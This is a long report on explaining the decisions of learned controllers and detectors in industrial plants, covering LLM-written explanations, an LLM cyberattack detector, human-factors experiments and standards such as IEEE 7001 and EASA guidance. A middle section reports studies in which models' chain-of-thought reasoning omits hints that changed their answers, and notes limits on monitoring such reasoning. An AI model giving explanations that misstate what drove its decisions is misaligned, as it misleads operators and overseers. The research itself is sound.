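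| Model and size (billions of parameters) | Explanations that quote a measurement | Typical time per explanation | Correct cause from evidence | Correct cause from raw readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3) | 14% | 0.2 s | 52% | 38% |
| Qwen 2.5 (7) | 15% | 0.5 s | 59% | 38% |
| Mistral (7) | 45% | 0.6 s | 47% | 5% |
| Qwen 2.5 (32) | 65% | 14.7 s | 52% | 41% |

A larger model wrote more specific explanations but was no better at finding causes from the evidence. When given raw readings, two of the models named the instrument as the cause almost every time. Larger commercial models might do better, although Kim's results suggest that they too can perform worse than a specialised tool.

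The rules do not guarantee that the text is right. Klymenko rated 50 accepted explanations and found 46 faithful to the evidence. The other four came from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, which had written 20 of the 50. Three of them described a signal that had become noisier as having a constant offset. Two more explanations gave the length of the fault as 40 seconds, which was the time the detectors took to decide. They passed because the number 40 was in the record. Klymenko built the system and was the only rater, and no operators have assessed it.

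The design also passes on the detectors' mistakes. The detectors were wrong in 26 of the 260 incidents, and every accepted explanation of those incidents stated the wrong cause. Somebody also has to build the formal method, which can choose only from the causes on its list. For the tower, an explanation model or a decision tree that runs the valves could supply the cause, and each has the risks already described.

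### Linking sentences to log entries, and using templates

Another way to limit invention is to make the model attach a log entry to every sentence. Software can then reject any sentence that has no entry or that differs from it. This would have removed the neighbouring unit's output from the tower's explanation. However, the text becomes little more than a list of events. A log records events but not their causes, so causal claims need another source. The rule also excludes anything true that nobody logged, such as a contractor's work on the pipe. Fixed rules also often cannot detect when a genuine entry fails to support its sentence.

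Safety messages leave no room for error, so engineers can write them in advance instead of having a language model generate them. They approve wording such as "Steam shut off by interlock. Pressure above 2 bar for 10 seconds" once, and operators learn to recognise it. But engineers must write a template for every case and update it whenever a limit changes, and operators cannot get answers to follow-up questions from a template. Writing templates for interlocks adds little work because engineers have to specify the interlocks anyway, but covering every possible move of a learned controller would take far more.

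Templates also help when the language model is slow or unavailable. Klymenko simulated 40 server failures, and the operator's template appeared within 10.3 seconds each time, but those tests used short time limits, while the main experiment allowed up to five minutes. Klymenko suggests showing the template at once and replacing it when the model's text arrives, which would avoid the wait.

### An attack detector that cites its evidence

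When a language model makes the decision itself, engineers have no separate record of the cause to compare with its explanation. Kong, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Explainable Cyberattack Detectors for Energy Industrial Control Systems*, tested a way round this. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to examine messages in Modbus, a common language for industrial controllers. Software reduced each message to six short items: its direction, the type of command, the device, the length, the time since the last message and any error code. The model used these items, a few examples and some general safety principles to label the message normal or critical.

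In a second call, the same model received the message and the finished decision, which it could no longer alter. As evidence, it copied out the items that supported the decision and proposed one change that should reverse it.

The table compares the language model with LightGBM, a conventional learned detector, on two public datasets.

| Dataset | Detector | Accuracy | Critical messages found |
|---|---|---|---|
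| CIC | Language model | 98.4% | 96.3% |
| CIC | LightGBM | 97.6% | 88.2% |
| LeMay | Language model | 98.2% | 100% |
| LeMay | LightGBM | 99.9% | 100% |

The language model's lead on CIC is doubtful. Kong and colleagues report using the same test messages for every detector, but the language model's scores imply that about 41 percent of those messages were critical, while LightGBM's imply about 20 percent. The task was also easier than real monitoring, which requires distinguishing different kinds of attack.

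To test the cited evidence, they changed the message and ran the detector again:

- With only the cited items left, the decision stayed the same in 95.6 percent of cases, with no loss of confidence.
- With the cited items removed, the decision changed in 73.2 percent of cases. The figure was 95.3 percent for critical messages and 44.2 percent for normal ones.
- With the model's own proposed change, the decision reversed in only 23.4 percent of cases.

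The difference between critical and normal messages makes sense. One strange command code can make a message critical, but a message is normal because nothing in it is suspicious, and removing one ordinary item leaves the others. The last result is the most worrying for anyone who wants to question the detector, because more than three-quarters of the changes that the model proposed to reverse its decision either failed to do so or were unusable.

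### Why altering the evidence is a better test than ratings

A person who rates an explanation sees the text but not the process that produced the decision, so the rating measures how plausible the explanation sounds. A reviewer would probably give the false story about the neighbouring unit a high score. Altering the evidence instead tests whether the model relied on it, because changing an item the model relied on should affect the decision.

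Careful reading of a model's written reasoning reveals only some of the steps that affected its answer. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) restarted small models 50 times from each step of their written reasoning on mathematics problems. In one solution, a step in which the model looked for an error made no difference to its final answer, but a later step with almost the same wording raised the chance of reaching that answer from about 52 to 94 percent. Language models that judged the text identified the important steps better than a simple baseline, but fell well short of what was possible. Training them specially for the task helped much less when the final answer was correct.

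People can help test explanations without rating them. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) describes a test in which people and language models read an explanation and predict how the model that wrote it will answer an altered question. On the tower, an operator could read the explanation and predict what the controller would have done if the temperature had risen by only four degrees.

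Kong's test removes three of six items, which destroys half the message, so the detector may react to the damage rather than to the loss of that particular evidence. Removing the same number of uncited items would help separate the two effects, but Kong and colleagues report no such comparison. Attribution methods have a similar problem when they invent readings for a missing sensor. The test also covers only the cited items, so the model's one-sentence justification could cite the right items but give a false account of why they matter. Even when the detector does rely on the cited evidence, that evidence may have nothing to do with an attack.

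### Whether stated reasoning reflects what drove the answer

Many recent models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Researchers test whether this reasoning includes what influenced the answer by asking a question twice, once with a hint towards a wrong option. If the model switches to that option, the hint evidently influenced it, and the researchers check whether the reasoning mentions the hint. In a 2025 study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in only 25 percent of such cases, and DeepSeek-R1's in only 39 percent.

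*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated this test on 12 open-weight models. A hint changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the model's reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7 percent of them. The rate ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 percent across models, and larger models did not reliably acknowledge hints more often. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 percent this time, but the hints were more explicit and the scoring was different, so this does not prove that models have improved. The overall rate was 82.6 percent under a second scoring method.

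Models mentioned the hint 79 percent of the time when it was a supposedly stolen answer key, but only 36 percent of the time when it was a claim that they had given the same answer before. In a rougher count based on keywords, signs of the hint appeared in about 87.5 percent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 percent of the final answers. A plant that shows operators only the final answer may therefore hide information they need.

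In a plant, most information reaches the model through tools that fetch logs and documents. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 15 models stated in their reasoning a decision to follow a preference. The same text appeared either in the user's message or in a tool's output. All 15 models stated the decision less often when the preference came from a tool, and less often when they had to infer it from raw material such as emails. Asking the models to name their sources narrowed the gap between messages and tools for seven models and widened it for four.

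These preferences concerned topics such as politics and ethics rather than valve settings. But a similar effect could occur if the system retrieved a shift note in which an operator urged everyone to use less steam. The model might then recommend a lower steam setting and cite only the temperature reading as the reason.

Stated reasoning is more dependable when the model needs it to do the task. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) reports that, across eleven models, reasoning remains informative when hiding an influence would require computation. The experiments used only simple hints, and the result would not hold if models could hide their reasoning in innocent-looking text. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) inserts errors into the reasoning to see whether the rest follows them, and finds that task difficulty affects how much the reasoning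 matters. Du and colleagues likewise found fewer important steps on easier problems. A long heat-balance calculation may therefore reveal more about an answer than a few lines about a routine alarm.

Researchers have also asked models what influenced them. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) discusses an experiment in which researchers trained two models to make choices using random weights for different factors, then asked them how heavily they had weighted each one. The models' reports correlated with the real weights at 0.54 and 0.50, where 1 is a perfect match. Untrained models could not guess the weights, so common sense does not explain the result. But the models may have learned a fact about themselves in training and then recalled it without observing their own decisions. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) trained models to predict how they would respond to changed inputs. When the models'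 behaviour shifted, their predictions shifted to match, even though the training examples had stayed the same.

Without such training, models are poor at this. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that they overwhelmingly fail to estimate what they would have decided in different circumstances. This is consistent with the low success rate of the attack detector's proposed changes. The paper's solution is to let the model send the altered question to a fresh copy of itself and see the result. An attack detector could do the same before telling an operator that a different command code would have made the message normal. Kong and colleagues' whole process typically took 0.9 seconds per message, so a few extra runs for each alarm would be practical.

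## What explanations change in operators' decisions

An explanation can pass every check against a system's records and still leave the operator's decision unchanged or make it worse. This problem is older than machine learning. Only experiments with people can show how an explanation affects decisions, and few researchers have run them in industry.

### What automation leaves to the operator

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating a plant can make the operator's job harder. Designers automate the tasks they understand well enough to specify and leave the rest to the operator, especially the response to faults that nobody foresaw. As automation improves, operators step in less often, but in more difficult situations.

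Meanwhile, operators lose the skill they need to intervene. Someone who adjusts a valve every 15 minutes has a feel for how fast the process responds, and that feel fades after months of watching a screen. Operators who take over suddenly also lack an up-to-date picture of the plant, because people build that picture by working with the process. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, where people rarely have to intervene, may need the most investment in training. *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) describes the same pattern in today's control rooms, where long periods of monitoring leave operators "out of the loop" and then an alarm suddenly makes their actions critical.

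An automation surprise is an action by an automated system that its operator did not expect and cannot easily explain. The term became common in the 1990s through research on pilots of highly automated airliners. The steam valve closing at ten past three is an automation surprise, as were the valve movements that led operators at Yokkaichi to ask whether they could stop the controller.

A surprised operator can overrule the system when it is right or accept its output when it is wrong, which is called over-reliance. An explanation that makes the system more convincing whether or not it is right will reduce the first mistake and increase the second. To reduce both, the explanation has to be more convincing when the system is right than when it is wrong.

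### An experiment in a Siemens factory

The best industrial evidence comes from a Siemens electronics factory in Zug, Switzerland. Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues recruited 56 employees there in 2021, everyone available on one shift, for *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024). They excluded six who ran out of time and two who obviously misbehaved from the analysis. The remaining 48 had worked for an average of 13.8 years.

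Each worker had 35 minutes to approve or reject 200 printed circuit boards from photographs. Twenty-eight of the boards had a missing, wrong or faulty component. Together the workers made 9,600 assessments. Everyone saw a photograph of a faultless board for comparison and an AI quality score from 0 to 100, where a score below 90 meant a likely defect. They knew the AI could make mistakes, but not how often. A randomly chosen group also saw a heatmap that highlighted where the board differed from a faultless one.

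The main measure was balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of faultless products approved and the share of defective products rejected. Ordinary accuracy would be misleading because a worker who approved everything would score 86 percent, compared with 50 percent on balanced accuracy.

| Measure | Score only | Score and heatmap | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 95.6% |
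| Defective products detected | 82.0% | 93.0% | 92.9% |
| Correct AI scores overruled | 6.5% | 1.4% | – |
| Wrong AI scores accepted | 13.6% | 3.1% | – |
| Typical time per product | 5.0 s | 4.9 s | – |

The heatmaps reduced both kinds of mistake without slowing anyone down. The workers who saw only the score did worse than the AI by itself. With heatmaps, 73 percent of workers did better than the AI.

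The design isolates the effect of the heatmap unusually well. Workers were randomly assigned to see heatmaps or not, and both groups saw the same products and scores on the same kind of screen, with the same time limit. Differences in AI accuracy therefore can't explain the gain. But a heatmap also shows the worker where to look, which a single number cannot do, so some of the gain may come from a shorter search rather than from the explanation of the score.

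The published percentages imply that the AI misjudged only five of the 200 products, missing two defects and raising three false alarms. A typical worker without heatmaps overruled about 13 of the 195 correct scores, while a worker with heatmaps overruled about three. Workers in both groups accepted fewer than one of the five wrong scores on average. Nearly all the gain therefore came from workers with heatmaps rejecting fewer correct scores. The drop in over-reliance is statistically significant, but it amounts to 15 wrong scores accepted out of 110 without heatmaps and 4 out of 130 with them, all on the same five products.

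Visual inspection suits this kind of explanation because workers already have the evidence in front of them. The heatmap marks a spot, and within seconds they can compare it with the reference photograph to see whether a component is missing, without having to trust the AI. They also do not need much expertise. When Senoner and colleagues repeated the task with people recruited online, heatmaps raised balanced accuracy by 6.3 percentage points, compared with 7.7 in the factory.

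Looking harder at the temperature reading will not show the night operator at the distillation tower whether the thermometer is broken.

### When explanations make wrong advice more convincing

Senoner and colleagues ran the same kind of experiment with 113 radiologists in the United States, who each searched 50 chest X-rays for lung lesions. Heatmaps again raised balanced accuracy, from 79.1 to 83.8 percent, though radiologists with and without them identified the same share of the X-rays that had lesions. Those with heatmaps overruled 17.9 percent of the AI's correct scores, compared with 27.6 percent for those without.

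But they also accepted more of its wrong ones, 49.2 percent compared with 42.3. Senoner and colleagues report this difference without a significance test, so it may be due to chance. Even so, the protection against wrong advice that heatmaps gave in the factory did not appear here.

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) gave people advice from an AI about as accurate as they were at judging the tone of reviews and answering law-school admission questions. Explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether or not it was correct, and did not make their final answers more accurate.

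Wrong explanations can do harm even when the advice is right. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel, 2026) describes earlier research in which people who read incorrect explanations inferred flawed reasoning from them and kept using it after the AI was removed. That should worry plant managers who hope operators will learn from a controller's explanations.

These cases most plausibly differ in whether people could check the explanation against something independent of the AI. The factory workers had a picture of a faultless product to compare with, but the radiologists had no picture of the same patient's healthy lungs, and a shadow that caused the AI's error could easily mislead them too. In a review, a few words seem to support almost any verdict, so pointing to them makes a wrong verdict look nearly as good as a right one.

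The kind of error matters as well. Senoner and colleagues mention dust and changes in lighting as causes of wrong scores in a factory, and a worker who looks at the marked spot can recognise dust. These are interpretations, because no experiment here varied one factor while holding the others constant. The lower accuracy of the radiologists' AI compared with the factory's may also have played a part.

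If the interpretation is right, designers have some control over which case they get. The message "Steam cut because the waste-heat temperature rose 8 degrees" gives the operator a reason to accept the valve's movement but no way to check it. If the message also included the reading of a second thermometer on the pipe, or the output of the neighbouring unit, the operator could compare the two figures, as the factory workers compared two photographs.

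Another approach is to make people think before they see the advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested screens that had people decide first, made them wait for the AI's suggestion, or showed it only on request. These designs reduced over-reliance compared with simply displaying an explanation. However, participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, so a plant that chose its screens by operator preference could end up with the least protective one.

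### Feeling that one understands

In August 2026, Truss and colleagues ran their own experiment to measure such impressions. Many people find the charts from attribution methods hard to read, so the researchers added text written by a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol. They recruited 128 people online and showed them seven charts, each once with the text and once without. The charts included SHAP and LIME scores and a heatmap from the Siemens task. After each one, participants rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that they understood how the model worked and that they trusted its prediction.

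With the text, average perceived understanding rose from 3.61 to 3.96 and perceived trust from 3.76 to 4.01. Ratings of understanding rose for all seven charts, with the largest increase, 0.53, for the Siemens heatmap. People who had rarely used such charts gained more than those who used them often. Only 75 of the 128 people passed all the attention and honesty checks, but their results were similar.

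These gains reflect how participants felt. Truss and colleagues did not test whether participants could read the charts correctly, spot a wrong prediction or decide when to rely on the model, and they recommend measuring all three before anyone uses such text where the stakes are high. A fluent but inaccurate description of the chart might have raised the ratings just as much, and more trust helps only when the prediction is reliable.

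In the paper's analysis, almost all of the rise in trust went together with the rise in perceived understanding. The paper gives two possible explanations: the text may really have helped people understand, or it may have given them an illusion of understanding that made the model seem more credible.

The wording of the text makes the second possibility hard to dismiss. The language model had instructions to include any relevant improvements in accuracy, so the text beside the Siemens heatmap included the fact that such heatmaps had raised inspectors' balanced accuracy from 88.6 to 96.3 percent. This is true, but it gave participants a reason to trust heatmaps in general and didn't help them judge the one on the screen. A control-room display would have the same fault if it ended every message with "This controller has cut steam use by 40 percent".

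### What operators in plants ask for

The EXPLAIN Project took its prototypes to their intended users. Its 15 partners worked on eight industrial applications between May 2022 and April 2025, including power generation, pulp production, mining and electronics inspection. The findings mainly concern operators' preferences, so they complement the experiments without replacing them.

Operators often do not distinguish between a model and its explanation, although designers think of them as separate pieces of software. If an anomaly detector correctly raises an alarm but the attribution method highlights the wrong pump, an operator may conclude that the alarm was false. A clear explanation may likewise lead operators to trust a poor model. Some users of the electronics inspection prototype suggested that an unclear or incorrect explanation could be a sign that the model had misread the image.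 This is a useful warning if the explanation is faithful to the model, but otherwise the fault may lie in the explainer alone. The project recommends evaluating the model and its explanations separately.

Operators also reason about causes and want to know how one part of the process affects another. Feature importance, which ranks a model's inputs by their influence, often reflects correlations instead. Operators care less about a model's internals than about why it made a decision, explained in terms that match their understanding of the process. The project advises evaluators to steer operators back to the model's output, because operators tend to start discussing the process.

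One result seems to contradict this. At a German power plant, operators who tried an anomaly dashboard rated its feature importance ranking as the most helpful part. They valued it because it could guide a field operator to the location of the problem, much as the Siemens workers used heatmaps. But high ratings do not show that the ranking is correct, and in Fung and colleagues' tests attribution often pointed to the wrong component.

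The other features operators liked also helped them act. The dashboard showed a signal's expected shape next to its actual shape, a comparison operators currently make by hand. It found similar past events, which were especially useful when they came with logbook entries that suggested a solution. It also grouped alarms that belonged to the same anomaly, so operators didn't have to search for them. Operators wanted the AI to alert them but leave the final judgement to them, and they preferred to open the dashboard when they needed it rather than have it always on view.

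### A simulated formaldehyde plant

Amazu and colleagues tested AI support in a more realistic control room, a simulator of a plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol and air. Their 92 participants were mostly master's students in chemical engineering, with an average age of 25. The researchers divided them into four groups of 23, each with one more form of support than the last:

- The first group had paper procedures and a full list of alarms.
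- The second had a system that filtered out less important alarms.
- The third also had its procedures on the screen.
- The fourth also had AI suggestions.

*Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) describes an AI support system that detected a fault before the alarm sounded, named the cause and possible consequences, and gave a shortened procedure adapted to the current state of the plant. A probabilistic model, which experts had built from the physics of the plant, identified the fault and a range of safe settings. A reinforcement-learning controller then calculated an exact setting, which the screen displayed only if it fell within that range.

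Participants dealt with three faults. The table compares the fourth group with the third to isolate the effect of the AI suggestions. The analysis covered 21 people in each of these two groups.

| Fault | Flood of alarms? | Significant differences with AI suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Tank pressure control fails | No | Faster reaction and recovery, fewer alarms |
| Main nitrogen supply fails | No | Faster reaction and recovery, fewer alarms, more accurate settings, safer outcomes |
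| Temperature control fails | Yes | More alarms acknowledged |

The benefit in the first two faults was mainly speed. Amazu and colleagues also report better overall performance, but for these faults they measured it only by ranking participants by recovery time. The share of participants who failed to bring the plant under control did not differ significantly for any of the three faults.

Abbas and colleagues compared 47 participants with and without the AI suggestions and found a possible drawback. Those with the suggestions reported a lower workload but also scored lower on situation awareness questionnaires. (The paper's abstract reports an increase in awareness, which its results contradict.) Plant outcomes were nearly the same in both groups. *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) describes the same trade-off and suggests that awareness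 may fall as operators come to depend on the system's guidance.

Eye-tracking supports this account. During critical alarms, participants with the AI looked more at the suggestion and less at the procedure. Working through a procedure makes a person read the plant's values one by one, while a ready-made setting lets them skip that step. One hopeful sign is that participants who found the AI easier to understand also reported greater awareness. But this is a correlation between two sets of questionnaire answers, and people who were following the plant closely may have found the suggestions easier to understand.

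The experiment tests decision support as a whole. It cannot isolate the effect of explanation because no group saw the recommended settings without the cause. A participant who ignored the cause and typed in the recommended setting would have been just as fast.

The suggestions were also always close to the best possible action, so following them blindly was a good strategy. Over-reliance could have caused visible harm only if some of the advice had been wrong. Testing students cannot show how skills built over years fade, which was Bainbridge's main concern.

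### Timing and detail in an emergency

The third fault is the closest of these tests to a real emergency. The reactor was at risk of overheating, and alarms arrived faster than participants could handle them. Filtering the alarms helped. Significantly fewer people in the second group than in the first let the reactor reach its highest temperature alarm. Adding an explanation, in the form of AI suggestions, on top of the filtering brought no measurable improvement except more acknowledged alarms.

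Explanations may still help in emergencies. With 21 people per group, the test could have missed a moderate benefit. Knowing the cause was also of little practical use in this case, because only a field operator could repair the fault. The person in the control room had to keep adjusting the reactor's cooling for up to 18 minutes, and knowing why it was heating up did not make that easier.

Too much detail can make people miss a mistake even without time pressure. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) asked people to estimate apartment prices using a simple model. Those who could see exactly how the model worked were better at predicting its output, but worse at noticing when it was badly wrong about an unusual apartment. The researchers suspected that information overload was the cause.

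The right amount of detail in an explanation depends on how soon the operator has to act. The EXPLAIN Project considers comparisons with past situations most valuable when time is not critical. It also warns that an explanation on a separate display competes with the process for the operator's attention. Mietkiewicz and colleagues describe a guidance system for nuclear emergencies that presents only the most relevant information. The system shortened response times in simulations, but its developers did not measure situation awareness.

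On the tower, the operator has about an hour but also has other units to watch. The first message could be a single line: "Steam cut from 40 to 15 percent. Waste-heat reading up 8 degrees, second thermometer unchanged." It gives the action, the reading that prompted it and the evidence against that reading, which is enough to send someone to check the instrument. Trends, similar past events and the controller's expected gains can wait until the operator asks. If the pressure interlock trips, the operator first needs to know what it has shut off and what still has to be done by hand, and the reason can follow once the tower is safe.

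Timing also affects whether operators keep their skills. Asking operators to decide before they see the machine's answer would waste time in an emergency, but there is time for it during the quiet hours of a night shift. After a routine valve movement, the display could prompt the operator to name the probable cause before showing the recorded reason. This would give operators regular practice at diagnosis, a skill Bainbridge feared they would lose, though none of these experiments tested it.

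## Turning explanation into a requirement that can be tested and enforced

"The system shall explain itself" is a poor requirement because almost any message would meet it. A plant buying a controller needs a requirement that its engineers can test before accepting delivery and that a regulator or court can check after an accident. The requirement has to specify who asks, which question the system answers, how quickly and accurately it answers, and which records it uses.

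### A requirement for the tower

For the distillation tower, a requirement for sudden steam cuts might look like this, with invented figures:

| What it specifies | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Recipient | The operator on shift |
| Question | Why did the steam valve close? |
| Time | A message appears within 30 seconds if the valve closes by more than 10 percentage points in five minutes without an operator's command |
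| Content | Whether the controller, a fixed limit or the interlock set the final position, which reading prompted the change, and what a second instrument shows |
| Records | Every value comes from the stored readings, valve positions and interlock status |
| Accuracy | The stated reason is correct in at least 95 percent of events |
| Validity | Approval covers one version of the controller and ends when anyone changes it |

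Engineers can test this on the tower's simulator. In one test, they raise the waste-heat thermometer's reading by eight degrees over 20 minutes while keeping the simulated waste liquid at the same temperature. The controller responds by cutting the steam. Its explanation passes if it gives the higher reading as the reason and adds that the second thermometer's reading has not changed. "The neighbouring unit warmed the waste liquid" would fail because nothing in the records supports it. A correct explanation would also fail if it took 40 seconds.

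Because the controller is learned, nobody can look up the true reason for a valve movement. Engineers can test a stated reason by repeating the event with the reading it names held at its earlier value and every other input unchanged. If the controller still cuts the steam, the stated reason was probably wrong. But if either of two readings would have been enough to trigger the cut, holding one steady makes no difference, so engineers would also have to try holding both. The altered inputs may also form a combination that never occurs in the plant, which is a problem for attribution methods too.

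Testing a single event proves little. If 5 percent of explanations were wrong, the chance of *n* correct ones in a row would be 0.95ⁿ, which first falls below 5 percent at *n* = 59. A run of 59 correct explanations is therefore good evidence that the error rate is below 5 percent, at least for events like those tested. If one explanation is wrong, the engineers need 93 events in total for equally strong evidence. Klymenko's language-model explanations, of which 46 out of 50 were faithful, would not have passed this test.

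An accurate message may still not help operators, so a second test measures whether it improves their decisions. Operators handle simulated steam cuts with and without the message. In half of the cases the thermometer has failed, and in the other half the waste liquid really is warmer. The message passes if operators choose the right next step more often with it than without it in both halves. Requiring improvement in both keeps a message from passing merely because it increases trust in the controller.

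### Finding out what people need to know

The figures and questions in a real requirement have to come from the people who will use the explanations. Luckcuck and colleagues advise engineers to consult representative samples of everyone whose trust will depend on the explanations, and to involve operators in both design and evaluation. In earlier work on safety-critical nuclear environments, they presented 16 stakeholders with scenarios, asked what they would want to know, and compared the answers with how people explain things. Sixteen people can reveal needs that designers have missed, but they are too few to show how common each need is or to justify a time limit such as 30 seconds.

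Scenarios also help with ethical requirements. People asked directly what a robot should do may give the answer that sounds most respectable, but they are less likely to do this when asked about a specific situation in a short story. At the tower, engineers could replay the night's screens, pause at ten past three and ask operators what they would check next. If most of them asked for a second thermometer reading, that reading would belong in the message.

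Leue and colleagues provide a checklist of nine general requirements. For example, the system must be able to adapt the timing and scope of an explanation, and it needs models of the recipient, the context and itself. The checklist is useful for finding gaps, but it contains no numbers, so a buyer would still have to decide what counts as a pass.

### Keeping explanations valid after an update

A system that passes its tests may later give wrong explanations if someone retrains the controller. *Towards Continuous Explainability of Complex AI Systems* (Mueller, Recker and colleagues, 2025) examines a similar problem in the car industry, where several linked AI tools process thousands of design requirements. Cars stay on the road for many years but AI tools change quickly, so an engineer may have to explain a result long after the tool that produced it has been replaced.

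One proposal is that every AI tool should record its identity, inputs, outputs, configuration and place in the sequence of tools. It should also record when and where it ran, who or what started it, why, and how well it performed. Explanations should be available in different forms, including documents that lawyers can use in court and data that other software can process. A user should be able to see a single indicator, such as a traffic light, and expand it into a full justification. Users should also know in advance roughly how complex an explanation will be to produce, because some take seconds and others take days.

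Mueller and colleagues have not yet built and evaluated such a system. The proposed records would show which version of a tool produced an old result, but not whether the explanations are still correct for a new version. The last row of the tower's requirement therefore requires explanations to be withheld after any change until the new version has passed the tests.

### What the standards grade

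IEEE 7001-2021, the published version of the P7001 draft, deals with five groups separately. Buiten, Dennis and Schwammberger, in *A Vision on What Explanations of Autonomous Systems are of Interest*, list them as users, the general public and bystanders, certifiers and auditors, incident investigators, and advisers in litigation. The draft that Winfield and colleagues described has a scale from 0 to 5 for each group. These are the levels for users:

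| Level | What users get | On the tower |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | The operator only sees the valve move |
| 1 | Written information about how the system works, with examples | A manual describes how the controller uses waste heat |
| 2 | Interactive training | The operator practises on a simulator |
| 3 | A brief, immediate explanation of the latest action on request | "Why did you close the valve?" |
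| 4 | An explanation of what the system would do in a given situation | "What would you do if the reading rose by four degrees?" |
| 5 | Continuous explanation adapted to the user and situation | The display adds detail on quiet nights and removes it in emergencies |

A buyer can demand a different level for each group, such as level 3 for operators and level 4 for investigators. But an assessor checks only whether the system has the required function. A controller that answered every "why" question immediately but gave the wrong reason could still appear to meet level 3. The levels are therefore a good starting point for a contract that adds its own limits on time and error.

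ISO/IEC (2025) published TS 6254, a technical specification on making AI systems explainable. It covers how to evaluate the component that produces explanations, and the role of explainability in checking the whole system. It is written for readers including developers, auditors and regulators who must judge whether an explanation is sufficient. It can help engineers choose an evaluation method, a choice IEEE 7001 largely leaves to them, but it is too general to set how many wrong explanations are acceptable for a distillation tower.

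### Aviation separates two kinds of explanation

Aviation regulators have gone furthest in turning explanation into a list of objectives. Under DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, engineers trace each requirement through the design to the source code. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) points out that engineers cannot do this for a neural network, because its behaviour comes from training.

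EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, published Issue 2 of its Concept Paper on machine learning in March 2024. It is guidance for developers seeking approval, not law. The paper separates explanation for end users, such as pilots and air traffic controllers, from explanation for developers, certifiers, maintenance staff and accident investigators. End users need information that suits the task in front of them, while the other group needs much more detail about how the system works inside. The paper sets 19 explanation objectives:

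| Objectives | What the developer should provide |
|---|---|
| EXP-01 to EXP-03 | A list of the people other than end users who need explanations, what they need, and the methods chosen |
| EXP-04 to EXP-08 | An estimate of confidence in each output, and recorded checks that inputs, outputs and confidence stay within their limits |
| EXP-09 | Records from which people can explain the system's behaviour afterwards |
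| EXP-10 to EXP-16 | Explanations for end users that are clear, relevant, timely and suitably detailed, with more detail on request |
| EXP-17 | Assurance that those explanations are valid |
| EXP-18 and EXP-19 | Training for end users, and warnings when conditions become unsafe |

EASA's guidance on timing is more specific than most research on the subject. If a system is about to lower an aircraft's undercarriage, it should tell the crew first, because the action changes how the aircraft flies. When the crew has no time to read an explanation, it can come afterwards. EASA also accepts that a good explanation may reduce trust, for example when it shows that the system is malfunctioning.

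The paper's advice on how detailed explanations should be is less convincing. It suggests that end users who trust a system may accept shorter explanations, while those with little trust may want more detail. But trust is a poor guide to how closely people should check a system, because an operator who trusts a failing system especially needs evidence that it is failing.

The main gap is in EXP-17, the objective that explanations be valid. EASA suggests ways for developers to show that they have met many of its other objectives, but it suggests none for this one. A developer could therefore have detailed guidance on the clarity and timing of explanations but none on proving that they are true.

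*A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026) describes how a British project uses these objectives to assess AI agents that control simulated air traffic. The agents display their plans as flight strips, the records that air traffic controllers use for each aircraft, and human experts assess the plans. The paper presents this assessment as a natural way to meet EXP-17. Experts can judge whether a plan is sensible, and logs can show whether the agent followed it, but neither establishes why the agent chose that plan, so the project would also need a test like the one for the tower.

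### From guidance to aviation rules

On 10 November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, a set of proposed rules that it describes as a response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The Act does not apply most of these requirements directly to aircraft but requires aviation regulators to take them into account. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* shows how EASA links its ethics objectives, which cover the risk that staff lose their skills, to the Act's articles on risk management, data, transparency and human oversight.

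The proposal covers AI in aviation generally. A second proposal is meant to connect these general rules to existing aviation law, and AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that it would follow in 2026. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the plan for the rule-making task, lists 17 sets of rules to amend.

EASA told the trade publication Halldale, in *Navigating the Runway*, that certified systems may not keep learning while they operate. Developers would have to train new versions separately and introduce them through a documented process. Organisations would also have to detect deviations and keep traceable records. These requirements would prevent the controller from changing unnoticed between a test and an accident. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, goes further and considers "black box" systems unsuitable for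 safety-critical work if nobody can understand or track how they reach decisions.

Issue 2 did not cover reinforcement learning, the method behind the towers and energy controllers described earlier. In June, EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 3, open for comments until 12 August, which adds reinforcement learning and AI based on written logic. It also covers "advanced automation", where the human user may be far away or absent. Issue 2 had already concluded that a fully autonomous system needs no explanations for end users because it has no end users. Investigators, maintenance staff and people on the ground would still need explanations.

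In a September paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) recommended that regulators ask applicants, among other things, whether the expected human role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operation. That question would suit any control room where an operator is supposed to catch the controller's mistakes.

### What nuclear regulators ask for

Nuclear regulators have said less about explanations in particular. Luckcuck and colleagues quote principles for robots in hazardous places that representatives of Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation helped write. Under these principles, autonomous components should be "as transparent and verifiable as possible" and operators should have good reason to trust them. British regulators generally set goals and leave the company running the plant to argue in a safety case that it has met them, while American regulators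 rely more on detailed rules.

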